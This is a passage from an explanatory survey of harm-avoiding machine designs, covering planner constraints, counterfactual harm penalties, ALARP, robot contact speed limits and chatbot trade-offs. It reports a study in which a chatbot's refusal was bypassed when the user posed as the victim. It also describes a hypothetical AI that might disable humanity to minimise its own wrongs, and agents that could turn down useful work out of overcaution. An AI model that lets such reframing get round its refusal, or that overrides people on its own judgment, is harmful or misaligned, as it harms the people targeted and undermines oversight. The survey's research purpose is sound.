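If the information is wrong, the agent may delete a paper that its catalogue lists as backed up when the backup tape is blank. A robot can make the same mistake about people. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a rescue-robot researcher describes hearing a colleague tell the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people. The robot only avoided sources of heat, so it might not have avoided someone in thick insulated clothing. If the information is merely incomplete,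 the agent can treat everything it is unsure of as dangerous, and will then refuse to delete any file whose backup it has not checked.

Unpredictable effects are harder to deal with. Suppose the delete command removes the wrong file once in 100,000 uses. The planner must either never use the command or use it with a small risk of harm, in which case harm is rare but still possible.

If other people or events can change things, a colleague might overwrite the tape after the agent copies the paper and before it deletes the original. The agent then needs to recheck each action just before carrying it out, as runtime filters such as shields do. Doing nothing may also become unsafe. An agent that stays idle while a disk overheats will lose files, so the plan with no actions no longer satisfies every constraint. Lindner and colleagues include outside events in their model, but they count a harm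 against a plan only if skipping some of its actions would have prevented it. Their rule therefore always permits doing nothing.

The planner also relies on its designers to list every relevant fact that an action changes and every harm that matters. Weld and Etzioni describe a construction robot that repairs a pothole and leaves a steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. If nobody has written a constraint against obstacles on the road, the planner accepts this plan.

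### An argument against zero harm

Once the world can change without the machine, there is a general argument against promising that it will never do harm:

1. In some situations, harm may follow whatever the machine does, even if it stops.
2. A useful machine cannot avoid all such situations.
3. Therefore, no useful machine can promise zero harm.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives an example that supports premise 1. It defines an action as absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. A car on a highway with other cars close on every side has no such action. If it brakes, the car behind may hit it. If it speeds up, it may hit the car in front, and if it keeps going, a car beside it may swerve into it.

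One objection is that premise 1 concerns any harm that follows an action, but a never-harming design has to exclude only harm the machine causes. If a driver in the next lane swerves into a car that is staying in its lane, most people would say the driver who swerved caused the crash. Whether a machine can run out of actions that cause no harm depends on the definition of harm. Under the formula of Richens and colleagues, the machine has such an action whenever the default action is available, because the default always has a harm of zero.

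Beckers and colleagues define harm in a way that can leave a machine with no harmless action. In their example, a driverless car harms its driver whether it hits a safety fence or a stationary car. A manufacturer could therefore keep a promise of zero harm by choosing a definition under which the machine always has a harmless option. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take a related approach for cars, replacing harm with fault.

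A rule against all harm gives no clear guidance when harm is inevitable, as Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) note in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour will keep moving even if its program finds no permitted command. Its designers have to decide in advance what it should do in that case, and to decide well they have to compare harms.

In support of premise 2, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car cannot avoid being boxed in, because this will happen on every highway with more than two lanes. A car forbidden from getting boxed in would have to stay in the parking lot.

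A factory robot behind a fence is a counterexample to premise 2. Suppose opening the gate cuts the robot's power, the arm takes half a second to stop, and people walk at 1.6 metres a second. If the gate is at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach, nobody can walk into the arm while it is moving. Stopping is always a safe action for this robot, and it can still do useful work. The guarantee assumes that the switch works, that nobody runs in or climbs the fence, and that the arm cannot throw anything over it. It also covers only injuries from the arm, not those from faulty products, such as a badly welded bicycle frame that could break under its rider a year later.

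Written rules can also restrict a robot to safer tasks. *AutoRT* (2024) describes a system that uses AI models to direct a fleet of robots. Its rules forbid the robots to attempt tasks involving people, animals or other living things, to handle sharp or electrical objects, or to lift anything heavier than a book. These rules keep the robots out of many dangerous situations, but they also rule out most of what a person might want a household robot to do.

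Premise 2 is therefore true of machines that have to work among people or inside their bodies, such as cars and insulin pumps. It is false of some machines that can work apart from people, and designers can guarantee that these will never cause the kinds of harm on a stated list.

### The duty to prevent harm

Asimov's First Law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, so doing nothing is no longer always permitted. Lindner and colleagues compare a rule against doing harm with an "Asimovian" rule, using the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it down another track, where it will kill one. The rule against doing harm forbids the robot to pull the lever but allows it to stand still. The Asimovian rule forbids any plan whose outcome includes a harm that some other plan would have avoided. Under this rule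 the robot may neither pull the lever nor stand still, because each choice leads to at least one death that the other would have avoided.

The Asimovian rule is also harder to check. A program can check whether a plan does harm by comparing it with versions of the same plan that leave out some actions, but it has to consider every other plan the robot could have followed to check whether the plan fails to prevent harm.

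Weld and Etzioni call an agent vigilant if it prevents people from harming themselves. A program that asks "Do you really want to delete all your files?" is vigilant in a small way. They consider extending dont-disturb so that the user can specify whose actions it covers: the agent's own, those of a particular person, or everyone's. With the last setting, the agent would try to stop anybody from breaking the constraint, which Weld and Etzioni expect people would find extremely annoying. They also worry that an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent. An agent can satisfy a ban on causing harm by making sure that its own next action is safe, but it can never finish preventing all harm, because someone may always be in danger in a place it has not checked.

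A limited duty of rescue is more practical. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a robot that works near a person in a space with safe and dangerous objects. If the robot predicts that the person is heading for danger, its planner generates points where the robot could intercept them and gives priority to those that keep the person furthest from the danger. The robot can do this because it has only one person to monitor and already has information about which objects are dangerous.

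Designers can also drop the duty to prevent harm. AutoRT's designers removed the "through inaction" clause from their version of Asimov's First Law because their robots have limited agency. They also ranked protecting the robot above obeying people, because people were more likely to ask for tasks that endangered the robots than the other way round.

### When every action carries some risk

Even without a duty to rescue, a ban on harm can leave a machine unable to act. D'Alessandro (2024) argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that an advanced AI might not be safe even if it followed a morality based on duties, such as the duty not to kill. A simple way to program such a duty is to forbid every action that has any chance of causing serious harm. But virtually every action has some chance of doing so, so the AI could not act.

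The obvious solution is to permit actions whose probability of harm is below some threshold, say one in a thousand. D'Alessandro objects that any threshold is arbitrary and gives no reason to choose one forbidden action over another. If an AI had to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, the rule would forbid both and would not favour the thousand deaths.

A threshold for single actions can also allow a larger total risk when that risk is split across several actions. Suppose an insulin pump is allowed a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 with each dose. It could not give one dose with a risk of 1.5 in 1,000, but it could give two doses with independent risks of 0.9 in 1,000 each, for a total risk of about 1.8 in 1,000. A limit on the total risk over a day or a lifetime would solve this problem.

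Anthropic's hard constraints for Claude apply mainly when Claude would knowingly and intentionally do something forbidden, or thinks it quite likely that an action is forbidden. In less clear cases, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh all the relevant considerations. Limiting the constraints this way keeps them from paralysing Claude, but Anthropic accepts that even if Claude complied perfectly, it could in principle contribute to a disaster such as a pandemic without knowing it.

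D'Alessandro also discusses a philosophical argument by Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), which concludes that people who hold some common views about duty ought to do as little as possible. The argument assumes that the reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a similar benefit, and also stronger than the reasons against allowing the harm. Suppose someone drives to a shop and slightly delays other people. This changes when some of them conceive, so different children are born. The driver has partly caused everything these children will suffer and every harm they will do to others. The trip also leads to many benefits, but under these assumptions they probably don't outweigh the harms. If the driver stayed at home, people would still suffer, but the driver would only be allowing it.

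D'Alessandro favours a reply by Unruh (2023), who argues that causing harm is no worse than allowing it if the action does not increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged in advance. A similar principle could help a machine avoid paralysis. Its program would count a possible harm against an action only if the action predictably makes that harm more likely for someone.

An AI that accepted the argument for doing nothing would not necessarily switch itself off. D'Alessandro worries that it might instead try to minimize the number of wrongs it commits over its whole existence. If it regarded creating new beings as wrong, and expected people to use it to create vast numbers of them, it might disable humanity first. This scenario requires an AI with enormous power and a very broad view of what it causes, so it has little relevance to a device like an insulin pump. But it shows that a machine designed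 to limit its total harm may do harm now to avoid doing more later. The dont-disturb condition rules this out because it applies after every action.

### Advice that anyone can read

A chatbot can refuse to answer, which usually seems safe, but it often does not know whether the person it is helping has good intentions. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked what they could say. It refused. When they said instead that they expected a coworker to do this to them and wanted to be prepared, it listed tactics with examples. Someone who wants to upset a coworker could therefore get these tactics by posing as the victim.

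Mattsson and colleagues asked whether a cleverer answer could help only honest users. They modelled this as a game between a defender and an attacker, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players know the value of every combination of moves, but they may not have enough computing power to work out how best to play. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice that both can read.

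In a very small game of this kind, the defender guards one of two doors and the attacker tries one. The numbers are the defender's losses.

| | Attacker tries left | Attacker tries right |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guards left | 0 | 1 |
| Defender guards right | 3 | 0 |

The defender's best strategy is to guard the left door at random three-quarters of the time. Her average loss is then 0.75 whichever door the attacker tries. The attacker's best strategy is to try the left door a quarter of the time, which makes her average loss 0.75 whichever door she guards.

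In a game with thousands of moves, it is hard to find out which of them are worth using. But if the attacker knows the defender's best strategy, he can see which moves it includes and which attacks do best against it. To find his own best strategy, he then only has to solve a set of linear equations, which is a much easier problem. Mattsson and colleagues prove that this method works for almost all games of this type. It follows that these three conditions cannot all hold:

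- **Maximal helpfulness.** In every game, the advice enables the defender to work out her best strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness.** In at least one game, the advice does not enable the attacker to work out his.
- **No situational awareness.** Both players receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can do any calculation the defender can, and can also solve the equations. Its condition on harmfulness is very weak, since a single game in which the attacker remains stuck would satisfy it. An AI that is maximally helpful in public must therefore help the attacker in every game. If the attacker cannot solve all the games alone, any two of the conditions can hold together, because the AI can advise the defender privately, advise both players, or say nothing.

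In the theorem, harmfulness means how much the attacker can work out, not whether advice leaves the defender worse off than she would have been without it. Suppose that without advice she always guards the left door. If the attacker always tries the left door too, she loses nothing, and public advice raises her average loss to 0.75. If he always tries the right door, she loses 1 each time, and the advice lowers her average loss to 0.75. The theorem does not establish which case is more common.

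Mattsson and colleagues also studied games in which the players lack information rather than computing power, and found that public advice can favour the defender. One game has four equally likely situations. Announcing the situation guarantees a win for the defender in two of them and for the attacker in the other two. If the AI announces the situation only when this helps the defender, she wins three-quarters of the time. If it always announces the situation, or never does, she wins half the time.

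In another of their games, an AI does harm even by staying silent. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker does not know which. Without an AI, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender's payoff is 2. If the defender is strong, her AI says so, because the attacker then stays away and her payoff is 3. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which gives the weak defender a payoff of −10. On average, having the AI reduces the defender's payoff from 2 to −3.5. The AI could prevent this by committing in advance never to reveal anything.

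AI companies can avoid the theorem's conclusion by finding out more about their users. Some already give only approved organizations early access to their most advanced models. If someone says a coworker is bullying them, a chatbot could also ask what has happened so far, although an attacker could invent an answer. Another option is to give less than maximal help. When Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude for an answer that would help only sincere users, its suggestions included keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague. These seem more useful for defence than for attack, but an honest user might have learned more from the list of tactics.

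The theorem does not show how much less helpful a chatbot would have to be to reduce harm by a given amount. It also covers only single exchanges between players with completely opposed interests. Mattsson and colleagues suggest studying repeated exchanges, in which an AI might know how common attackers are without being able to identify them. Such an AI could weigh the expected benefit of an answer against the expected harm, but it would no longer be a never-harming design.

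## Minimally harming designs

When a useful machine cannot avoid all harm, its designers can still try to keep the harm small. "Minimal harm" can mean at least three things, and programs that use different meanings may choose different actions from the same options. Let B(a) be the expected benefit of action a and H(a) its expected harm, both measured against the default action.

- A least-harm program chooses the action that minimizes H(a).
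- An exchange-rate program chooses the action that maximizes B(a) − wH(a), where w is the amount of benefit it demands for each unit of harm.
- A ceiling program chooses the action that maximizes B(a) among those for which H(a) ≤ h.

Suppose a program has to choose a dose of a drug, and the default is no treatment. The table shows how many patients in every 1,000 each dose helps and how many it harms.

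| Dose | Helped (B) | Harmed (H) | B − 2H |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 50 | 1 | 48 |
| Medium | 80 | 4 | 72 |
| High | 100 | 12 | 76 |

The least-harm program gives nobody the drug. The ceiling program with h = 5 chooses the medium dose. The exchange-rate program can make any of the four choices, depending on w. It chooses the high dose if w is 2, the medium dose if w is 5, the low dose if w is 20, and no drug if w is 100.

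In an exchange-rate program, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm, as with the delivery robot. A ceiling program has the opposite weakness, because it gives no weight to harm below the ceiling. If a slightly stronger medium dose helped 81 patients and harmed 5, the program would switch to it, harming one more person to help one more.

### Cleaning up and using less

Weld and Etzioni's planner also handles a weaker constraint, restore(C), which requires the agent to clean up after itself. If a plan with goal G starts in world W₀ and ends in world Wₙ, it satisfies restore(C) if, for every object that C could be about,

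if W₀ ⊨ C, then Wₙ ⊨ C or G ⊨ ¬C

where ¬C means that C is false. Anything that was true of an object at the start must be true again at the end, unless the goal itself requires it to be false. An agent that searches old mail may uncompress the files as long as it compresses them again afterwards. Under dont-disturb, it could not uncompress them at all.

The planner first finds a plan that achieves the goal, without considering tidiness. It then checks what each action in the plan would leave out of place and adds a goal of putting it back. Cleaning up can make a new mess, as when someone wipes crumbs off a counter onto a clean floor, so the planner has to check the added actions too. If it cannot find a way to clean something up, it skips that item. The user's orders override restore, but not dont-disturb.

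This method can leave a mess that the agent could have avoided. If two actions would achieve the goal and only one does permanent damage, the planner may choose the damaging one in the first stage and be unable to repair the damage in the second. It could go back and try the other action, but Weld and Etzioni warn that this might mean searching every way of achieving the goal. They did not run into the problem in the cases they studied, because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse.

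Some harm is irreversible. Weld and Etzioni give the example of an omelette, which can't be made without breaking eggs. To keep the number of broken eggs low, they suggest another constraint, min-consume, which would tell the agent to use as little of a resource as possible, but they leave the method for future work. A planner can check a limit of three eggs by examining one plan. To establish that three is the minimum, it must rule out any plan that uses fewer, and in the worst case it must examine every plan that makes an omelette. If there are ten steps and four ways of doing each, there are about a million plans. The planner can save some work by abandoning any unfinished plan that has already used three eggs, but this does not help if the plans differ only in their last step.

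Min-consume is a least-harm design restricted to plans that achieve the goal. The restriction stops the agent from saving eggs by not making an omelette, but it also means the agent will break every egg in the house if no other plan works.

### A penalty for harm

Richens and colleagues propose an exchange-rate design that uses counterfactual harm. Their harm-penalized utility is

V = U − λh

where U is the person's utility, h is the harm compared with the default action, and λ is the program's "harm aversion". An action's gain in expected utility over the default is its expected benefit minus its expected harm, so its gain in expected V is

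expected benefit − (1 + λ) × expected harm

The exchange rate w is therefore 1 + λ. With λ = 0 the program maximizes expected utility, and with λ = 9 it requires ten units of benefit for each unit of harm. A negative λ would make it give up some of the person's expected utility to do more harm.

Richens and colleagues tested the idea on aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They took a model of its effects from *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means* (Crippa and Orsini, 2016), which combined five placebo-controlled trials with 1,581 patients in total. The trials measured symptoms on a 30-item scale, with each item scored from 1 to 7. In the combined results, the average improvement over placebo rises with the dose to a peak of 10.4 points at 19.3 milligrams a day, then falls slightly.

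Richens and colleagues treated the improvement at each dose as uncertain, with a bell-shaped distribution, and took no drug as the default. They measured expected harm in points on the symptom scale. With λ = 0 the best dose is 19.3 milligrams, and with λ = 100 it is 17.3. They report that a dose lower than 19.3 milligrams can reduce expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the drug's effect.

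These percentages are correct for the model, but they don't show how small the harm is. By the researchers' formula, expected harm is about 0.005 points at 19.3 milligrams and 0.0005 at 16.3, the dose that gives the 90% reduction. The lower dose also loses 2% of the effect, or about 0.2 points. That is more than 40 points of average improvement lost for every point of harm avoided.

The harm in the model also differs from the kind that concerns most doctors, because the spread of the bell curve comes from Crippa and Orsini's uncertainty about the drug's average effect, not from differences between patients. Richens and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that the errors in the curve's two parameters were independent. Crippa and Orsini had found that the errors partly cancel out, and they gave a 95% confidence interval of 7.5 to 13.3 points for the improvement at 19.3 milligrams. With the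 cancellation included, the expected harm at that dose is practically zero. The model also leaves out side effects, which are a common reason for prescribing less of a drug.

Newer trial data support a lower dose without any counterfactual calculation. *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Furukawa, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines 12 studies of aripiprazole involving 3,228 adults. It estimates that 10.2 milligrams a day achieves 95% of the maximum effect, although the dose at which the effect levels off varied from 10 to 20 milligrams depending on the fitting method. Side effects increase with dose, so there is usually little reason to go much higher. The study by Richens and colleagues is best read as a demonstration of how to use the penalty, not as evidence about this drug.

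### Aversion to harm and aversion to risk

Their example of Alice's investment assistant shows how a penalty for harm differs from the usual penalty for risk. The default is to leave her $80 investment as it is. The figures below are in dollars.

| Action | Average return | Standard deviation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Multiply the stake by 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 158 |
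| Make the extra trade | 110 | 100 | 0 |
| Cancel | 80 | 0 | 51 |

Cancelling is the least risky action, but it does harm because Alice loses whatever she would have made above $80. The extra trade is as risky as leaving the investment alone, yet it harms nobody, since she ends up $10 better off whatever the market does.

A risk-averse assistant maximizes the average return minus λ times the variance (the square of the standard deviation). If it multiplies the stake by K, its score is 100K − 10,000λK², which is highest when K = 1/(200λ). With λ = 0.001, it multiplies the stake by 5 and scores 250, compared with 100 for the trade and 80 for cancelling. With λ = 0.004, the best multiple scores 62.5, the trade 70 and cancelling 80, so it cancels. The assistant switches from multiplying the stake to cancelling at λ = 0.003125, where the best K is 1.6. The trade doesn't score highest at any value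 of λ.

A harm-averse assistant maximizes the average return minus λ times the expected harm. Each further multiple of the stake adds $100 to the average return and about $8.33 to the expected harm. The assistant never cancels; it multiplies the stake by 20 if λ is below about 11.9 and makes the trade if λ is above that.

Many investors would not want an assistant that was averse only to harm. Even with λ = 10, it multiplies Alice's stake by 20, so a $100 loss becomes a $2,000 loss. She has about a 16% chance of losing money. A penalty for harm prevents the assistant from cancelling a good investment because of ordinary market swings, but Alice may also want a limit on her losses.

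### When doing nothing does the least harm

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. A least-harm program would therefore withhold the earlier example's treatment 2, even if it were the only treatment available and would raise survival from 50% to 80%.

Richens and colleagues can reply that their program weighs harm against benefit, but this works only if λ is fairly low. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, so it scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, while no treatment scores 0.5. The program therefore withholds the treatment if λ is above 3. In the aripiprazole study λ was 10 or 100, and using either value here would result in a net 300 more deaths per 1,000 patients.

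Beckers and colleagues prefer to change the default. If patients can reasonably expect a cure, withholding an effective treatment harms them. But some defaults make their method very cautious. In one of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures the patient (utility 1) or kills them (utility 0). Suppose the risk of death is 1%. With a default utility of 1, the expected harm is 0.5 for medication and 0.01 for surgery, so a least-harm program chooses surgery. With a default of 0.5, because the patient has got used to the medication, the expected harms are 0 and 0.005, so the program chooses medication, giving up an average gain of 0.49 to avoid an average harm of 0.005.

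Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage because it captures the idea that one should not risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed. Some patients would agree, but others would rather have the operation, so a program could ask patients which they prefer.

### Counting people and counting harm

Another objection concerns comparisons between more than two options. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) describe two invented trials of tuberculosis treatments. One compares strong antibiotics with no treatment, and the other weak antibiotics with strong ones. They rank the six possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects), and the table combines the results.

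| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, for 1/6 of patients | 4, for 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2, for 1/2 | 5, for 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | 3, for 5/6 | 6, for 1/6 |

Suppose a patient's outcomes under no treatment, weak antibiotics and strong antibiotics are unrelated. Strong antibiotics then give a better outcome than no treatment for 58% of patients and a worse one for 42%. Weak antibiotics do better than strong ones by the same margin, but no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for 69%. A program that switched whenever the change would help more people than it harmed could cycle through the three options forever.

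The circle arises because the program changes its default at every step. If it compares each of the three options to no treatment, each has a single harm score, and the scores cannot form a circle. The example also depends on counting how many patients are worse off and ignoring by how much. Li and colleagues distinguish the harm rate, the share of people made worse off, from the harm value, the expected loss. A designer who minimizes only the harm rate may accept a few deaths to avoid many small harms.

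Even a correct total does not show who is harmed. Beckers and colleagues compare two policies that each do one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Under one policy the victims are random, and under the other they all belong to the same poor minority. Most people would object much more strongly to the second policy, although the totals are equal.

The paper proposes adding a fixed penalty to the total whenever the average harm in some group exceeds the average for the whole population by more than a set margin. In this example the overall average is 0.01. If the 1,000 victims all lived in a neighbourhood of 2,000 people, the average there would be 0.5, and a margin of 0.1 would trigger the penalty. Someone has to list the groups in advance, so the method doesn't protect a group that nobody thought of.

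Designers can also weight harms to different people separately. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) does this for a judge who decides whether to release or detain someone before trial. The first penalty applies if the judge's decision leads to a crime that the other decision would have prevented. The second applies if the judge detains someone who would have committed no crime if released. Data can determine the average of the second penalty but not of the first, because the first depends on what the same person would have done under both decisions.

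### Setting the exchange rate

Someone has to choose w for an exchange-rate program, and an inappropriate value can lead to absurd choices. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an objection by Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) based on Russian roulette. A player can use a gun that kills with probability 1/6 or one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose the two results are independent, and a program gives one point if the first gun spares someone whom the second would have killed, and half a point for the reverse. The first gun scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 0.12 and the second scores half of 1/6 × 6/7, or 0.07, so the program chooses the first gun even though it is more likely to kill.

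Koch and colleagues reply that the same choice can be reasonable elsewhere, even with the same numbers. Suppose 5/6 of arrested people would commit no new crime if released without bail, and 6/7 would commit none if they had to pay bail. Bail would then prevent a new arrest for 14% of people and cause one for 12%. A judge might still reasonably release them without bail if the judge thinks harm done by the state is worse than harm it fails to prevent. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences meet the standard conditions for consistent choice, provided the description of each option includes what would have happened under the alternatives as well as what did happen. A consistent preference can still be unreasonable, as the Russian roulette case shows, so someone has to justify the rate for each use.

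What people accept in everyday life does not settle the rate. Beckers and colleagues imagine a driverless car with a one in a million risk of a fatal crash per trip at the speed limit, and half that risk at 80% of the limit. If a death is a million times as bad as a normal trip is good, and a slow trip is only slightly worse than a normal one, the slower speed does less expected harm. Most buyers would still want the faster car. Beckers and colleagues can reproduce this preference by treating very small probabilities as zero. That may describe how one driver thinks, but it is a bad rule for a manufacturer, because over a billion trips the higher speed would kill about 500 more people.

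### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance, *ALARP "at a glance"*, takes its definition from a 1949 court case about a mine. The owner must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

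A draft checklist from the pipeline industry, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), summarizes the regulator's test as a formula. A precaution is not worth taking if

cost ÷ benefit > 1 × DF

where DF, the disproportion factor, is greater than 1. Suppose a guard for a robot arm costs £60,000 and would prevent injuries valued at £20,000, a ratio of 3. With a factor of 2 the owner may leave it off, and with a factor of 5 the owner must fit it. The greater the risk, the less weight HSE gives to the cost.

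The disproportion factor works like w in an exchange-rate program. But in the aripiprazole model the patient receives both the benefit and the harm, while in a factory the owner pays for the guard and the workers run the risk. That is a good reason to require the owner to spend more than the reduction in risk is worth. ALARP also corrects the weakness of a simple ceiling, because an owner whose factory is already within a legal limit must still take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable.

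Engineers have begun to apply ALARP to AI. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) uses it to decide whether a complex model, such as a neural network, offers enough benefit to justify its risks in safety-critical work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends it for the most advanced AI systems. If a system had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, an ordinary risk assessment might treat the harm as infinite, and the paper suggests that ALARP eases this problem. But ALARP helps only if someone first gives extinction a finite value. Otherwise, any precaution that made extinction less likely would have an infinite benefit, and no cost would be grossly disproportionate to it, including the cost of never building the system.

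### The less harmful of two answers

AI companies often train chatbots by comparing their answers. A person or another AI model sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a scoring model, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. In one version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the instructions include the question "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?"

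Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) object in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* that this tolerates harm, because the method rewards one of the two answers even when both are harmful. They also criticize the rest of the instruction, which asks for the answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. They point out that a polite answer can be dangerous, and they cite an experiment in which people rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

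One can reply that the comparison measures harm and does not limit how good the final answers can be. A chatbot trained on the scores may produce an answer less harmful than either of the two the judge saw. People also tend to find it easier to say which of two answers is worse than to put a number on the harm in each.

This reply is limited because the usual kind of scoring model can rank a thousand answers without showing whether the best one is harmless. Only the difference between two scores affects which answer the model predicts people will choose, so scores of 3 and 1 mean the same as 103 and 101. Developers need a separate test for harmlessness, such as asking experts whether each answer is acceptable, and the chatbot needs to be able to refuse when none is. But if developers reward only the less harmful answer, the chatbot will often be rewarded for refusing, so they also train it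 to be helpful.

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also point out that judges see answers out of context, while much of the harm depends on who uses an answer and how. Stating the maximum dose of a painkiller may help a nurse but endanger someone who is suicidal. Better instructions to the judges would not solve this, because a judge who sees only the text cannot tell which of them asked.

Anthropic's January 2026 document for Claude combines two of the three designs. It sets hard constraints on a few kinds of help and, for most other requests, has Claude weigh benefits against harms with no fixed rate for trading one against the other. Developers' policies for dangerous capabilities can be just as imprecise about how much risk they allow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one developer for promising to keep risks to an "acceptable" level and to prevent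 "severe harm" without defining either. It recommends that the company state the most risk it will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a number of deaths or amount of economic damage.

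## How a program keeps a machine within a limit while it runs

The simplest way to enforce a harm bound while a machine runs is to set fixed limits on what the machine can do, such as how fast an arm may move, how much insulin a pump may give, how much money a software agent may spend, or which files it may open.

Ordinary products already work this way. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) argue that a machine does not need moral reasoning to be safe. Lawn mowers have guards over their blades, lift doors have sensors, and people don't use chainsaws in daycare centres. The same approach can work for programs that nobody can predict. The designers of Google's AlphaGo might not have known its next move, but this endangered nobody because the program could only play Go.

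Most useful machines need outputs more dangerous than that. A fixed ceiling also stays the same in every situation, so it has to be low enough for the worst situation the machine may face. Engineers have a formula for calculating this ceiling for robots that work beside people.

### Speed limits for robots that touch people

In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share space with factory workers. It lists how much force each part of the body can take before contact becomes painful. Most of the specification, including the unchanged contact limits, is now part of a full standard, ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025).

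A robot can measure its speed before a collision but not the force the collision will cause, so engineers have to convert one into the other. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the conversion by treating the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part as a mass m_H at rest, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k.

1. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that speed is m_R v ÷ (m_R + m_H).
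2. By then the two masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R m_H ÷ (m_R + m_H).
3. The spring has stored this energy. A spring pushing back with force F stores F² ÷ 2k.
4. Setting the two energies equal, with F at its permitted maximum, gives the top speed:

v_max = F_max ÷ √(kμ)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) reprints some of the specification's figures. The force limit is 140 newtons for both the hand and the chest, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. Stiffness is 75 newtons per millimetre for the hand and 25 for the chest, and effective mass is 0.6 kilograms for the hand and 40 kilograms for the chest. The specification's estimate of a robot's effective mass is half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load, so an arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts that carries 2 kilograms has an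 estimated effective mass of 10 kilograms.

| Body part | Top speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 0.68 |
| Chest | 0.31 |
| Hand, trapped against a table | 0.16 |

The chest is softer than the hand and can absorb three times as much energy before the force reaches 140 newtons. The robot must still move more slowly near the chest, because the chest is heavier and doesn't get pushed out of the way as easily as a hand. For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice the force, which would double the allowed speeds for the chest and the free hand.

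The figure for the trapped hand comes from treating m_H as infinite, because the hand cannot recoil. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification applies the lower force limit to lasting contacts but leaves the masses unchanged, which gives a speed of 0.68 metres per second for this robot. By the same spring model, an arm that hit a trapped hand at that speed would press on it with about 590 newtons, four times the force limit.

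The estimate of the robot's mass can also be wrong, because the mass a person feels in a collision depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues cite experiments in which the specification's estimate was often too high, which slows the robot needlessly, and could miss hazards in certain postures. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that the method lets heavy robots exceed the force limits. If the 10-kilogram arm really acted like 20 kilograms, it would hit a chest with 181 newtons instead of 140 at the permitted 0.31 metres per second. The error would hardly matter for a free hand, because the hand's small mass determines most of the result.

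The pain limits come largely from tests at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The tests did not include short contacts, so the allowance for those is extrapolated from the slow-pressing results. Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, later tested impacts directly, using a pendulum on more than 100 people, and calculated separate limits for impacts and for pinching. The standard covers workplaces where the only people near the robot are working adults, so its limits would be a poor guide for a household robot near a toddler.

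The permitted speed also depends on contact area, because pain depends on pressure. A rounded surface that spreads the force over twice the area permits twice the speed, while a screwdriver tip permits a much lower speed. The same arm may therefore be harmless with a padded gripper but dangerous with a blade. This is one reason ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and says that only a whole application, including the tool and the task, can be validated as collaborative.

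A limit on the robot's speed cannot keep every collision within the force limit, because the v in the formula is the robot's speed relative to the person. Someone who swings a hand at 1.5 metres a second into a stationary robot arm would meet a force of about 310 newtons, which is above even the doubled limit.

The speed ceiling also slows the robot even when the nearest person is at the other end of the building, because it is set as if contact were always possible. *A General Safety Framework* describes newer methods that apply the contact limit only when someone is near, and otherwise rely on keeping a distance. These methods need sensors that reliably detect people, which a fixed ceiling does not.

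### Permissions for software agents

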